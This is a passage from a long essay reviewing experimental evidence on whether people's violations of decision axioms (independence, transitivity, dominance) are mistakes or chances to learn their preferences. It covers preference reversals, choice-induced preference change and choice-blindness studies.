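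They conclude there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This seems too strong for repetition. People changed their gambles in 79% of the conflicts with that axiom and never simply dropped it. The comparison with the absurd control rule failed because few people had accepted that rule, so it produced only seven conflicts. Branch independence has the same problem, with eight conflicts. The conclusion is better supported for independence, because the online experiment found the same thing with far more conflicts.

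Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives, with 451 Americans. The effect held up but was much smaller than in the laboratory data. On average, people who had broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control rule. The laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. The online participants may have paid less attention, since 78% of them accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. Still, they left most of their violations uncorrected, even though this is one of the two best-supported axioms.

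People correct some violations more readily than others. Bayle and colleagues suggest that independence, dominance and branch independence are harder to apply because they involve mixtures of gambles, but also that people understand independence and reject it. If people fail to see a violation, defenders of the defect view can still call it a mistake, whereas an informed rejection counts against the axiom.

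There is some evidence that some people reject independence even when they understand it. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Eli (2017), who trained people in independence and two rival rules, then tested their understanding. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made the Allais choices, which violate independence.

A better explanation of the problem doesn't necessarily bring people closer to expected utility either. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) let people bet on the colour of a ball. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Under Savage's theory nobody should bet on white, because the probabilities of green and yellow add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. Some participants could also let a coin toss choose between green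 and yellow, which gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the proportions.

Among people who had watched two explanatory videos, 23% of those with the coin option bet on white, compared with 58% of those without it. Among people who hadn't watched the videos, the figures were 37% and 45%. So the videos seem to have moved people towards Savage's theory in one version of the experiment and away from it in the other, though the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance. None of these people saw a conflict in their own choices, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people respond to one.

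### Counting the people who never wanted the axiom

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider their gambles only if they had accepted the axiom that those gambles broke. Their results therefore leave out anyone who turned down an axiom, broke it and would have kept breaking it, although such people may be the clearest cases of rejecting the axiom.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, included such people in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of repetition in which the same odds appear in a different arrangement. They used no control rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. Every participant then reviewed all of their choices related to an axiom together, whether or not the choices broke it.

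In this study, a violation counts as a mistake if the person ends up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if she ends up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Across all four axioms, people followed the axiom throughout in 59% of cases. About a quarter of cases were clear violations, and about 70% of those were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance and between 73% and 91% for the other three axioms.

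Herweg and colleagues could classify fewer than half of the 237 people in their main analysis. Of those they classified, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke them only intentionally. That last group is about 23% of the 237.

These figures probably overstate how many people reject the axioms. When someone breaks an axiom and then changes nothing, perhaps because she is tired, her violation counts as intentional if she had rejected the axiom at the start and as unclear if she had accepted it. A violation counts as a mistake only if the person goes back and changes her gambles, so inaction can add to the intentional violations but never to the mistakes. Herweg and colleagues reply that people had changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This is evidence that some people in the intentional cases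 were thinking about the axiom, but it leaves the other 71% of those cases open to doubt.

People who turn an axiom down may still agree with it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has no strong reason to have the rule determine her choice.

When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had turned an axiom down at the start, the intentional share in Bonn fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom (for transitivity, from 73% to 43%). But including such people would not have reversed the Ohio result. By Bayle and colleagues' count, 286 of the 1,870 relevant choices in Ohio came from people who had turned down the axiom in question, and roughly 70 of those choices broke it. Even if all of these violations were intentional, adding the 59 cases in which people dropped an axiom gives about 130, compared with 218 cases in which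 people changed their gambles to fit an axiom.

Much of the disagreement must therefore arise at the start, when people decide whether they want the axioms. People accepted the axioms about 85% of the time in Ohio, but only 61% in Bonn. The control rules in Ohio may have made the axioms look good by comparison. The Bonn experiment also described the axioms more precisely and tested a different set. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, because the experiments differed in all of these ways at once.

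Herweg and colleagues also picked gambles that give people a reason to break the axioms. In this pair, each column shows what each gamble pays if a particular event happens, with the event's probability at the top.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Dominance requires choosing Gamble 1, because both gambles give a 20% chance of €30 but Gamble 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%. Yet if someone takes Gamble 1 and the event in the last column happens, she will find that she would have won €30 with Gamble 2. She could reasonably choose Gamble 2 to avoid that regret.

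To see how much this mattered, the researchers showed another 112 people the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and odds, which made the prizes they might miss harder to see. Nobody violated dominance, but for the other three axioms, the share of violations that were intentional stayed about the same (71% to 87%). Regret over a visible missed prize may explain why some people choose a dominated gamble, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the intentional violations.

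### Showing people the conflict without naming a rule

Benjamin and colleagues tried to explain as little as possible to their participants. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back for another session two to four weeks later. The students chose between the same investment plans several times, in different formats. For example, a plan might appear once as two 50–50 chances in a row and once as a single list of overall odds. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed her both on one screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. She could then change either choice, both or neither.

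As a check, about half of these screens showed pairs of choices that already agreed. Students who attended both sessions revised conflicting choices to remove the conflict 46% of the time, but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. They were clearly responding to the conflict, though some may only have wanted to look consistent, since the screen told them their choices differed.

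By the end of the second session, the students' choices conflicted in 8% of the possible cases, down from 22% at the start. Benjamin and colleagues had divided independence into several small steps, each easy to see when two choices appeared side by side. People accepted nearly all of these steps. This suggests that people in other experiments resisted independence partly because they had difficulty seeing what it requires.

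The exception was a regret-related step requiring that a choice not depend on what might have happened instead. Students broke it about 14% of the time both at the start and at the end. Some people who make the Allais choices may therefore accept most of the reasoning behind independence and object only to ignoring what they gave up.

If a student's choices formed a cycle, Benjamin and colleagues showed her the options together and asked her to rank them, or tick a box to decline. Students ranked them 73% of the time. When they declined, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred (46% of refusals), while only 15% of refusals were because all the options seemed equally good. The students who didn't know what they preferred had neither rejected transitivity nor admitted a mistake, and they may not have had a preference yet.

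These experiments probably differ in much of what they found because people saw different things when they revised their choices. In Osnabrück, many people read a good reason to break the axiom, and it persuaded some of them. In Ohio, they saw a rule they had already accepted and no reason to break it. At Cornell, they saw only two choices that were hard to tell apart side by side. Although a defender of the defect view could say that the Cornell screens helped people think clearly, two choices look most alike when nobody mentions the reasons for treating them differently. A person who forgot those reasons might wrongly revise her choice.

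### A correction or a change of mind

Even if most people revised their choices to fit the axioms, that would not show which view is right, because both predict it. People could be recovering preferences they had all along, as the defect view holds, or changing their preferences after noticing a conflict, as the learning view holds. The experiments so far were mostly designed to test whether people accept the axioms, rather than to distinguish between these two explanations.

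Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students why they had revised their choices. In 46% of cases, they said their first choice had been a mistake, which fits the defect view. In another 38%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. That second answer was too common to ignore, even though people aren't always good judges of why they change their minds. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants remarked that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. That person may have been using the rule to decide something they were still unsure about.

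The second Cornell session, held weeks after the first, provides a more objective test. If reconsidering uncovers a settled preference, people should arrive at the same one each time. Students became much more consistent within the first session, where the median number of conflicts fell from six to two, but their choices matched only slightly better across sessions. At the start of the two sessions, 68% of a student's choices matched, and at the end 72% did. Even among students who saw the same sums of money both times, the figure rose only from 73% to 78%.

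This is some evidence against the idea that they were recovering latent preferences. It could have happened because they partly worked out their preferences afresh each time, or because many of them were nearly indifferent between the plans. Students did seem to retain something from the first session, since they began the second with fewer conflicts than they had at the start of the first, even when the sums of money were new. They may have learned about their attitude to risk, or merely how to read the diagrams.

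The direction of the revisions is another clue. If errors cause conflicts, people should usually revise towards the choice they made in the simplest format, where errors ought to be rarest. Benjamin and colleagues found no such tendency, but students did tend to move towards the riskier plan. The researchers explain this by suggesting that most of the students were quite willing to take risks all along, and that errors had made them look more cautious than they were. That would fit the defect view. But the revisions would look the same if a student who had never thought seriously about retirement had become bolder as she considered the plans, which might also have happened.

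To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask each person the same questions many times before pointing out any conflict, then see whether she revises towards her most frequent choice, as a noisy chooser would. They could also randomize which conflict or argument a person sees first. The order should make little difference to her final choice if she has a settled preference, but it could make a large difference if she is still forming one. The Osnabrück results hint at such an effect, since people moved in both directions after reading different arguments. But which argument they read depended on their earlier choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from differences between the people who read it.

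## How costly inconsistency is, and whether experience removes it

If inconsistency is a defect, it should leave people worse off and so give them a reason to get rid of it. Researchers have looked for this harm and studied how inconsistency changes with experience. But some of the inconsistency they record comes from slips, which reveal little about people's preferences, so it helps to know first how much remains after allowing for them.

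### Slips and real cycles

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum separates slips from preferences by asking each question at least twice. If someone answers the same question differently within one session, he assumes that at least one answer was a slip, and he uses the rate of such switches to estimate how often people slip. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, applied this method to 100 people choosing between gambles such as these:

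| Gamble | $96 | $90 | $14 | $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| C | 85% | 5% | 0% | 10% |

A is plainly better than B, and B than C. Yet in the first round of questions, people chose C over A 64% of the time, perhaps because C lists two large prizes and A two small ones. Birnbaum had suspected that people might get the two easier comparisons right and the harder one wrong, which would produce a cycle.

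In that first round, 13 people gave exactly this cycle for one set of gambles and 17 gave it for a second, similarly built set, but only three gave it for both. Slips would produce this result. Someone who always means to take the better gamble but slips one time in five will produce the cycle 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% of the time, and having done it once makes her no more likely to do it again. Someone who really had the cyclic preferences, and slipped as often, would produce it 51% of the time. Over the whole study, people who gave the cycle for the first set repeated it for the second in 18% of cases, while those who took the better gamble all three times repeated that pattern in 74% of cases. The cycle was the most repeated pattern for only two of the 100 people, and for one of them it tied with another pattern.

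Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, likewise argued that nobody had produced unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals. Later work makes this look too sweeping, because whether cycles appear depends on the gambles. Suppose three gambles each pay one of three sums with equal probability: $2, $4 or $9 for the first, $1, $6 or $8 for the second, and $3, $5 or $7 for the third. The first pays more than the second in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the gamble likelier to pay more will therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, without making a mistake. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that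 cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on noise.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate real violations of transitivity from noise, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. They found a substantial share of real violations in two older datasets, without assuming any particular model of noise. Many of the cycles seen in experiments are still probably slips. If real cycles are rare in everyday choices, that limits how much people could lose or learn from them.

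Preference reversals need a similar check. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that noise can make people's choices favour a different gamble from their prices, even if everyone's preferences are stable. Suppose everyone truly prefers the long shot to the safe gamble, and their prices reflect this 90% of the time but their choices only 60% of the time. Then 40% will choose the safe gamble, but only 10% will put a higher price on it, so people will look more cautious when they choose than when they set prices.

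Under fairly strong assumptions about the noise and about how preferences vary between people, stable preferences still can't lead a majority to choose the safe gamble while a majority values the long shot more highly. O'Donoghue and colleagues looked for this pattern in 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. They could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the first group and 12% of the second.

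This is a weak test because it uses only group totals. The two recent studies had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow a normal distribution, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments, though the normality assumption could also be at fault. But the differences no longer ran in one direction, as people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when valuing in the other half. I think that choices and valuations probably do differ, but that the textbook pattern of more caution in choices is partly due to noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic's own test for slips still holds because it used each student's combination of answers and not just the totals.

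### Looking for the victims

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off. They reviewed 107 articles on money pumps and found no case of anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person's cyclic preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only four tested whether people lost anything by them. None of 200 publications on the axiom of irrelevant alternatives showed that violating it left people worse off. For framing effects, they found only some negotiation studies, in which the number of deals business students reached could affect their grades. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. The replies named ten studies, but only one seemed worth a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

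They point out that a lack of evidence of costs isn't evidence that there are none. Many researchers assumed there were costs and never looked for them, and some may have looked, found none and failed to get the result published. Money pumps are also an unlikely place to find costs, because a dealer would have to find someone with cyclic preferences, work out what they were, and finish trading before she noticed. Gustafsson thinks the mere possibility of exploitation is enough, so a lack of real cases wouldn't count against his view. A more ordinary victim would be someone with a bad pension or an overpriced phone contract, whose losses nobody had traced to her inconsistency.

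Two studies in the review compared consistent people with inconsistent ones. In one, 125 academics, almost all of them economists, estimated probabilities about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their estimates was not correlated with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. However, this study tested beliefs, and preferences can't be checked against medical records in the same way. In the other study, more than 800 people answered 72 questions, and those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average. The researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, but average earnings are still an imperfect standard, since a cautious person may willingly accept a lower average.

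### Consistency and household wealth

The best evidence that inconsistency is associated with real losses comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households to make 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that they had an equal chance of being paid from either one, but not both. The relative price of points in the two accounts changed between decisions.

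Suppose that in one decision Olga can have up to 100 points in X, up to 50 in Y, or a mix, giving up two points in X for each point in Y. She takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another decision the limits are 50 in X and 100 in Y, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. Each time, the combination she chose in the other decision would have used only 80% of her budget. She has passed up each combination in favour of the other, so no ranking in which more points are better can explain both choices.

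The researchers' consistency index measures how much a person's budgets would have to shrink for all such conflicts to disappear. Someone whose choices fit a single ranking scores 1. Olga's budgets would have to shrink by a fifth, so she scores 0.8. She has also wasted points. Both of her combinations give an even chance of 20 or 40 points, but in the first decision she could have chosen 40 points in X and 30 in Y, which gives an even chance of 30 or 40.

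The average score was 0.881. People with higher incomes and more education scored higher, and older people scored lower. Choi and colleagues compared each household's wealth with the score of the person who mainly managed its finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, those with a score one standard deviation higher had 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%. The estimate changed little when they also allowed for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. Households with higher scores were also more likely to own their home, which Dutch tax law strongly favours.

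This correlation could arise in several ways without inconsistency making anyone poorer. Wealthier people may have had more practice at dividing money between assets, which the task resembles. A general skill with numbers may help people both to score well and to save. Some participants took a three-question reasoning test, and each extra correct answer went with about 12% more wealth. Controlling for that test somewhat reduced the estimated link between consistency and wealth but didn't eliminate it. Choi and colleagues interpret the consistency score as a sign of a broader ability to make good decisions. If they are right, training someone to be consistent wouldn't necessarily make her richer, because it might not improve that broader ability.

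Bad choices can also score high on the index. Someone who put every point into X in all 25 decisions would score a perfect 1, even though she would often be buying the more expensive points.

People's scores also aren't very stable. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, estimated how much of the variation in such scores reflects lasting differences between people. They rate a value below 0.5 as poor and a value of at least 0.75 as good. Comparing two halves of each Dutch participant's answers gave 0.503. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the usual correction for length would give about 0.67 for all 25 decisions, which is still only moderate. In one of their own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend, and scores five months apart gave 0.511.

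Careless mistakes don't seem to be the main reason the scores are unreliable. When Nitsch and colleagues let people revise some of their earlier choices, their scores didn't improve. The researchers think a more likely reason is that most people are fairly consistent, so there is little difference between them to measure. Unreliable scores usually weaken a correlation and seldom create one, so they don't explain away the link with wealth. But they are a good reason not to judge any individual by her score, and to want the result repeated elsewhere.

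### Accuracy against coherence

Inconsistency might also be a side effect of deciding well. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people with limited time and attention often face a trade-off between the quality of their decisions and their coherence, meaning how well those decisions fit together. In Thorstad's *Accuracy and Coherence*, someone is choosing between three cars with automatic transmission:

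| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A very simple method is to buy the cheapest car and look at safety only if two prices are equal. This method never produces a cycle, but she would end up buying the one-star car. A better method is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper car otherwise. She will now choose A over B and B over C, since each of those pairs is close in price. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she will choose C over A, which makes her preferences cyclic.

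Thorstad thinks such cases are common, for two reasons. People decide better if they have several methods and use the one that suits the problem, but different methods may give conflicting answers to similar problems. More complex thinking also tends to be more accurate, but it can go wrong in more ways. If so, an experimenter who finds that someone is inconsistent can't conclude that the person is irrational, because avoiding the inconsistency might have meant making worse decisions.

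Arkes and colleagues describe a similar result from biology. In a model of winter foraging, where animals risk both starvation and predators, an animal with middling energy reserves survives best if it chooses feeding place B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Defenders of the defect view have a good reply about the cars. If the buyer decided that a star was worth $600 to her, she could subtract $600 from each car's price for every star it has, which would leave $16,600, $17,100 and $17,200. She would then rank the cars A, B, C, with no cycle and no loss of quality. So accuracy and coherence conflict only for someone who doesn't know what a star is worth to her or can't spare the effort to work it out, which describes most car buyers. The argument therefore excuses a good deal of inconsistency in people with limited time, but it gives little support to the learning view, because the buyer's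 cycle is a harmless by-product of her method that she may never notice.

### Practice without a penalty

In many experiments, people answer each question only once, perhaps before they have got used to the task. For *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 questions about gambles five times. They gave no feedback, and nobody exploited inconsistent answers. Participants could also decline to choose, but if the final draw landed on a question they had declined, they had to answer it then and pay a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents.

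| Broke the rule at least once in the round | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 62% | 33% |
| Independence | 32% | 25% |
| Transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Dominance | 7% | 3% |
| Always making a choice | 16% | 15% |

The share of people whose choices in a round fitted a single strict ranking rose from 34% to 57.5%, and the average time per decision fell from 21 seconds to 8. Among the axioms about which gamble to choose, independence had the smallest fall in violations, and that fall could be due to chance. The rows can't be compared too closely, because people could violate independence in only one pair of questions but could violate the rule about irrelevant alternatives in many. Still, if all violations were slips and practice removed slips, one would expect a clearer fall in every row that involves choosing a gamble.

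The noise model can explain much of this as people becoming more careful with practice. The learning view can explain it too, if people noticed conflicts and settled them as they went. But people may instead have found a shortcut. Someone who decides halfway through always to take the less risky gamble will become faster and more consistent without learning anything about her tastes. Choi and colleagues warn that in their own task, too, a simple rule can make choices fit a ranking that isn't the person's own.

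The last row doesn't fit the learning view well. If facing a question repeatedly helped people form a preference, fewer should have put off choosing by the fifth round, but the share hardly changed, and 20 people put off choosing between the same difficult pair of gambles in all five rounds. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some people may regard certain options as impossible to rank, although these two gambles were also complicated and worth little, so people had little reason to make the effort to compare them.

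In Birnbaum's study, by contrast, practice reduced an error. Allowing for slips, Birnbaum and colleagues estimate that the share of people who preferred C to A fell from 75% in the first round to 44% in the last, though nobody had told them that A was better. Hardly anyone would knowingly choose the worse gamble, so these people were learning to see what the gambles offered, and the defect view describes them well.

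### What people learn from losing

Inconsistency declines much faster when someone profits from it. In the four studies of cost that Arkes and colleagues found, experimenters traded with people who showed preference reversals, much as the dealer did with Carla and her two tickets. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, had halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5% after nine. In Chu and Chu (1990), reversals fell from 55 to one among people who had gone through three trades, and from 39 to five among those who had gone through at most two. In a fourth experiment, only two of 54 people still showed reversals after three rounds.

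Without such trading, the results are mixed. Reversals became much less common over five rounds of one auction experiment, but didn't decline at all over six rounds of another experiment with real money.

The trading results suggest that people can become less inconsistent. They fit both the defect view and the learning view, because both predict that people will be less inconsistent when they lose more by it. Wicksteed predicted the same a century ago. To decide between the two views, we need to know whether people learned what they preferred or only learned to stop losing money.

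Carla chose ticket A but priced A at $3 and B at $5. She could stop the dealer by choosing B, by raising her price for A, or by lowering her price for B. Any of these might follow from a better understanding of what the tickets are worth to her. But she could also lower her price for B only because high prices have been getting her into trouble. An experimenter who counted only reversals would see the same improvement in either case.

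Two of the results suggest that people sometimes learn no more than this. In the remaining trading study, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), reversals were no less frequent after the trading, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%. People seem to have limited their losses without settling which gamble they preferred. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that experience in a market eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, so that more people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe gamble. They attributed this to a feature of their procedure. Even so, people who had discovered their true preferences should have had no reason to start reversing in the opposite direction.

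Evidence from real markets is similar. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List gave people at an American sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. Because the assignment was random, about half of them should have wanted to swap. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45% of dealers. Dealers may have been more willing to trade even before they became dealers. But in a later experiment, List found that experienced traders were also willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars, which they didn't deal in. Trading sports cards probably hadn't taught them how much they liked chocolate. More likely, it had made them comfortable with giving things up.

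As with Nadia's flats, a real change in what Carla wants should carry over to new cases. To test this, an experimenter could remove the dealer and give her gambles that nobody had traded with her. If she has only learned to be careful around dealers, her prices and choices should start to disagree again.

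## Whether noticing a conflict changes what people value

If the learning view is right, noticing a conflict should sometimes change what people value, and the change should last. It isn't enough for Carla to stop contradicting herself, because she might do so only to stop losing money. Psychologists have studied related changes since the 1950s, but mostly in people whose likes or opinions conflict with something they have done or said, not in people with cyclic preferences.

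### Liking what one has chosen

The oldest method is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. A person rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates the set again. Usually her rating of the chosen item rises and her rating of the other falls. Psychologists call the total change the spread.

Most of them explained it by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's 1957 theory that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict, and change their attitudes to get rid of the discomfort. Someone who picks one of two similar posters gives up whatever she liked about the other, and she can ease the discomfort by deciding that the other wasn't so good. The feeling resembles the discomfort Savage reported when he found a cycle in his preferences. So the free-choice experiment seemed to show that conflict changes what people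 like.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that the same result can arise when nobody's preferences change. Suppose Petra likes a print of a harbour at 6 out of 10 and a print of a garden at 4, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. A quarter of the time she will rate both prints 5, and an experimenter looking for pairs with equal ratings will ask her to choose between them. She chooses the harbour because she likes it better. When she rates the prints again, her ratings will average 6 for the harbour and 4 for the garden. The chosen print seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point, a spread of 2, although Petra likes both as much as before.

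A comparison group that never chooses doesn't solve the problem. If equal numbers of people prefer the garden and the harbour, their second ratings will move in opposite directions and average out to no change. Without the choices, the experimenter can't tell which way to expect each person's ratings to move. Fixed preferences can also account for the sticker experiment, in which children took the previously rejected colour 37% of the time, close to the predicted third.

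To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some people chose before the second ranking, as usual. Others chose after it, so their choice couldn't have affected how they ranked the prints.

| Average spread, in places | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
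| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the second experiment, people expected to receive the print they chose, which should have made the choice more uncomfortable. But about half of the usual effect still appeared before anyone had chosen, compared with about four-fifths in the first experiment. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance in the first experiment and was of borderline statistical significance in the second.

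Chen and Risen also offered a theorem. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that it is wrong as stated, although a more limited version holds. The two experiments don't depend on the theorem. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) likewise produced the artefact in simulations of people with fixed preferences.

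Researchers can also avoid the artefact without asking a comparison group to choose at the end. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) list three methods that Risen and Chen proposed: getting everyone to make the same choice, using choices that reveal nothing about the chooser, and controlling what people choose.

Some older experiments had already got everyone to make the same choice. In one from 1967, people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who were free to refuse came to agree with the essay more than those who had to write it. This supports March's idea that acting against one's professed opinions can change them, but the writers would presumably have moved towards whichever side the experimenters picked. In another, from 1959, people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had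 a mild one. Wolfson feared that Jane might likewise come to value music because of the effort she had put into it.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a study by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people believed they were choosing between options that flashed by too quickly to see. The options were in fact dummies, so the choices revealed nothing about the people making them. Afterwards, people rated the supposedly chosen option more highly if they thought they had chosen it themselves, but not if they thought a computer had.

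Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies (2,191 participants) whose designs avoid the artefact. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. With an effect of this size, someone who had made a choice would show more spread than someone in a comparison group about 61% of the time. Chen and Risen were right about the method, but choosing does seem to have a modest effect of its own.

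*Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment in which people chose between gambles and their earnings depended on their decisions. The researchers paired gambles with clearly better or clearly worse ones, so they could determine at random which gambles people would choose. Choosing a gamble didn't make people like it more. This is a clean test of whether choosing alone changes preferences, but it provides little evidence about hard choices, because people aren't torn about rejecting a clearly worse gamble.

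How long the effect lasts is less clear. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, describe the earlier evidence for lasting changes as mixed. Lee and Holyoak (2023) found that people's ratings of two options move apart while people are still deliberating, and that this goes with more confident and more consistent choices. They also found that part of the movement later fades. The fading doesn't support the learning view, but the timing does, because it suggests that people re-examine the options to decide and aren't only defending a decision they have already made.

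Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the choice was made. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests a charitable reading, that people learn what they like the way they learn what others like, by observing choices. On that reading, it makes sense for Petra to think better of a print because she once picked it. But a blind choice is no evidence of what a person likes, and people change their ratings after one anyway. That change doesn't come from better information, and it depends on a false belief about how the choice came about, so most people would probably not have agreed to the process. An ordinary hard choice does better on both counts, because comparing two prints side by side can reveal differences that a person missed when she rated them one at a time.

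### Defending a choice one didn't make

Johansson and colleagues showed 40 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting people who mentioned something odd only at the end. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

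Later in the same session, people chose from the same pairs again. They picked the face they had first chosen 93% of the time when there had been no swap, 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. So people who missed the swap chose the face they had originally turned down more often than not.

The effect seems short-lived for faces. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 25 people rate the faces on the day of the experiment and again about two weeks later. On the first day, the gap in rated attractiveness between chosen and rejected faces was 0.38 standard units after a swap and 0.91 when people had explained their real choice. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.58.

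Political opinions may be different. Strandberg and colleagues asked people in Sweden how far they agreed with twelve statements about issues such as who should run the schools. They answered on a tablet, which secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. An experimenter then went through the two altered answers and two unaltered ones with each person. Some people only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give reasons. People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. A week later they answered the same questions on paper.

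| Answers on the opposite side a week later | First experiment (140 people) | Second experiment (232 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and accepted | 41% | 47% |
| Altered, but corrected | 10% | 8% |
| All altered answers | 26% | 27% |
| Left alone | 12% | 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect because people mostly accepted alterations to answers they had been unsure of, and many of those answers might have drifted across the midpoint anyway. This is a version of the problem Chen and Risen identified, in which sorting people by what they do makes stable groups look as if they had changed. The tablet randomly chose which answers to alter, so the fair comparison is between all the altered answers and the unaltered ones. By that comparison, a few minutes' conversation about a false record still moved an extra 10 to 14 answers in every hundred across the midpoint for at least a week.

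Not everyone who goes along with a swap has been fooled. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people report more of the swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). Some who don't report a swap may notice that something is wrong but doubt their own memory or be reluctant to say so.

Choice blindness does badly by the standards that distinguish learning from mere change. A person may well endorse her new opinion, but she has received no new information about schools, only false information about herself. The process also works only if she doesn't notice it, as with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

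A defender of the learning view might reply that participants at least heard some arguments for the other side, even if they made them up themselves. Among the answers people accepted, giving reasons did add about 10 points to the immediate shift on a 100-point scale. But if the content of their arguments was persuading them, we would expect those who talked for longer to shift further, and they didn't noticeably do so. They also couldn't have weighed these arguments against their earlier reasons, because they didn't realise they had ever thought anything else.

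These experiments aren't a direct test of the learning view, because people who miss the swap have no conflict to think about. People who did notice a mismatch usually corrected it and kept their original opinion. But the experiments do show that people can hold a new preference for a week and give sincere reasons for it without having learned anything. Lasting change is therefore necessary for the learning view but far from sufficient. The results are also a reason to be cautious about the Cornell students' reports that answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

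### One case against a principle

Moral philosophers often test a general principle against a particular case. If the principle gives an unacceptable answer, they revise the principle or, sometimes, their opinion about the case. Experiments on this method come closer to what the learning view describes, because each participant holds both of the conflicting views.

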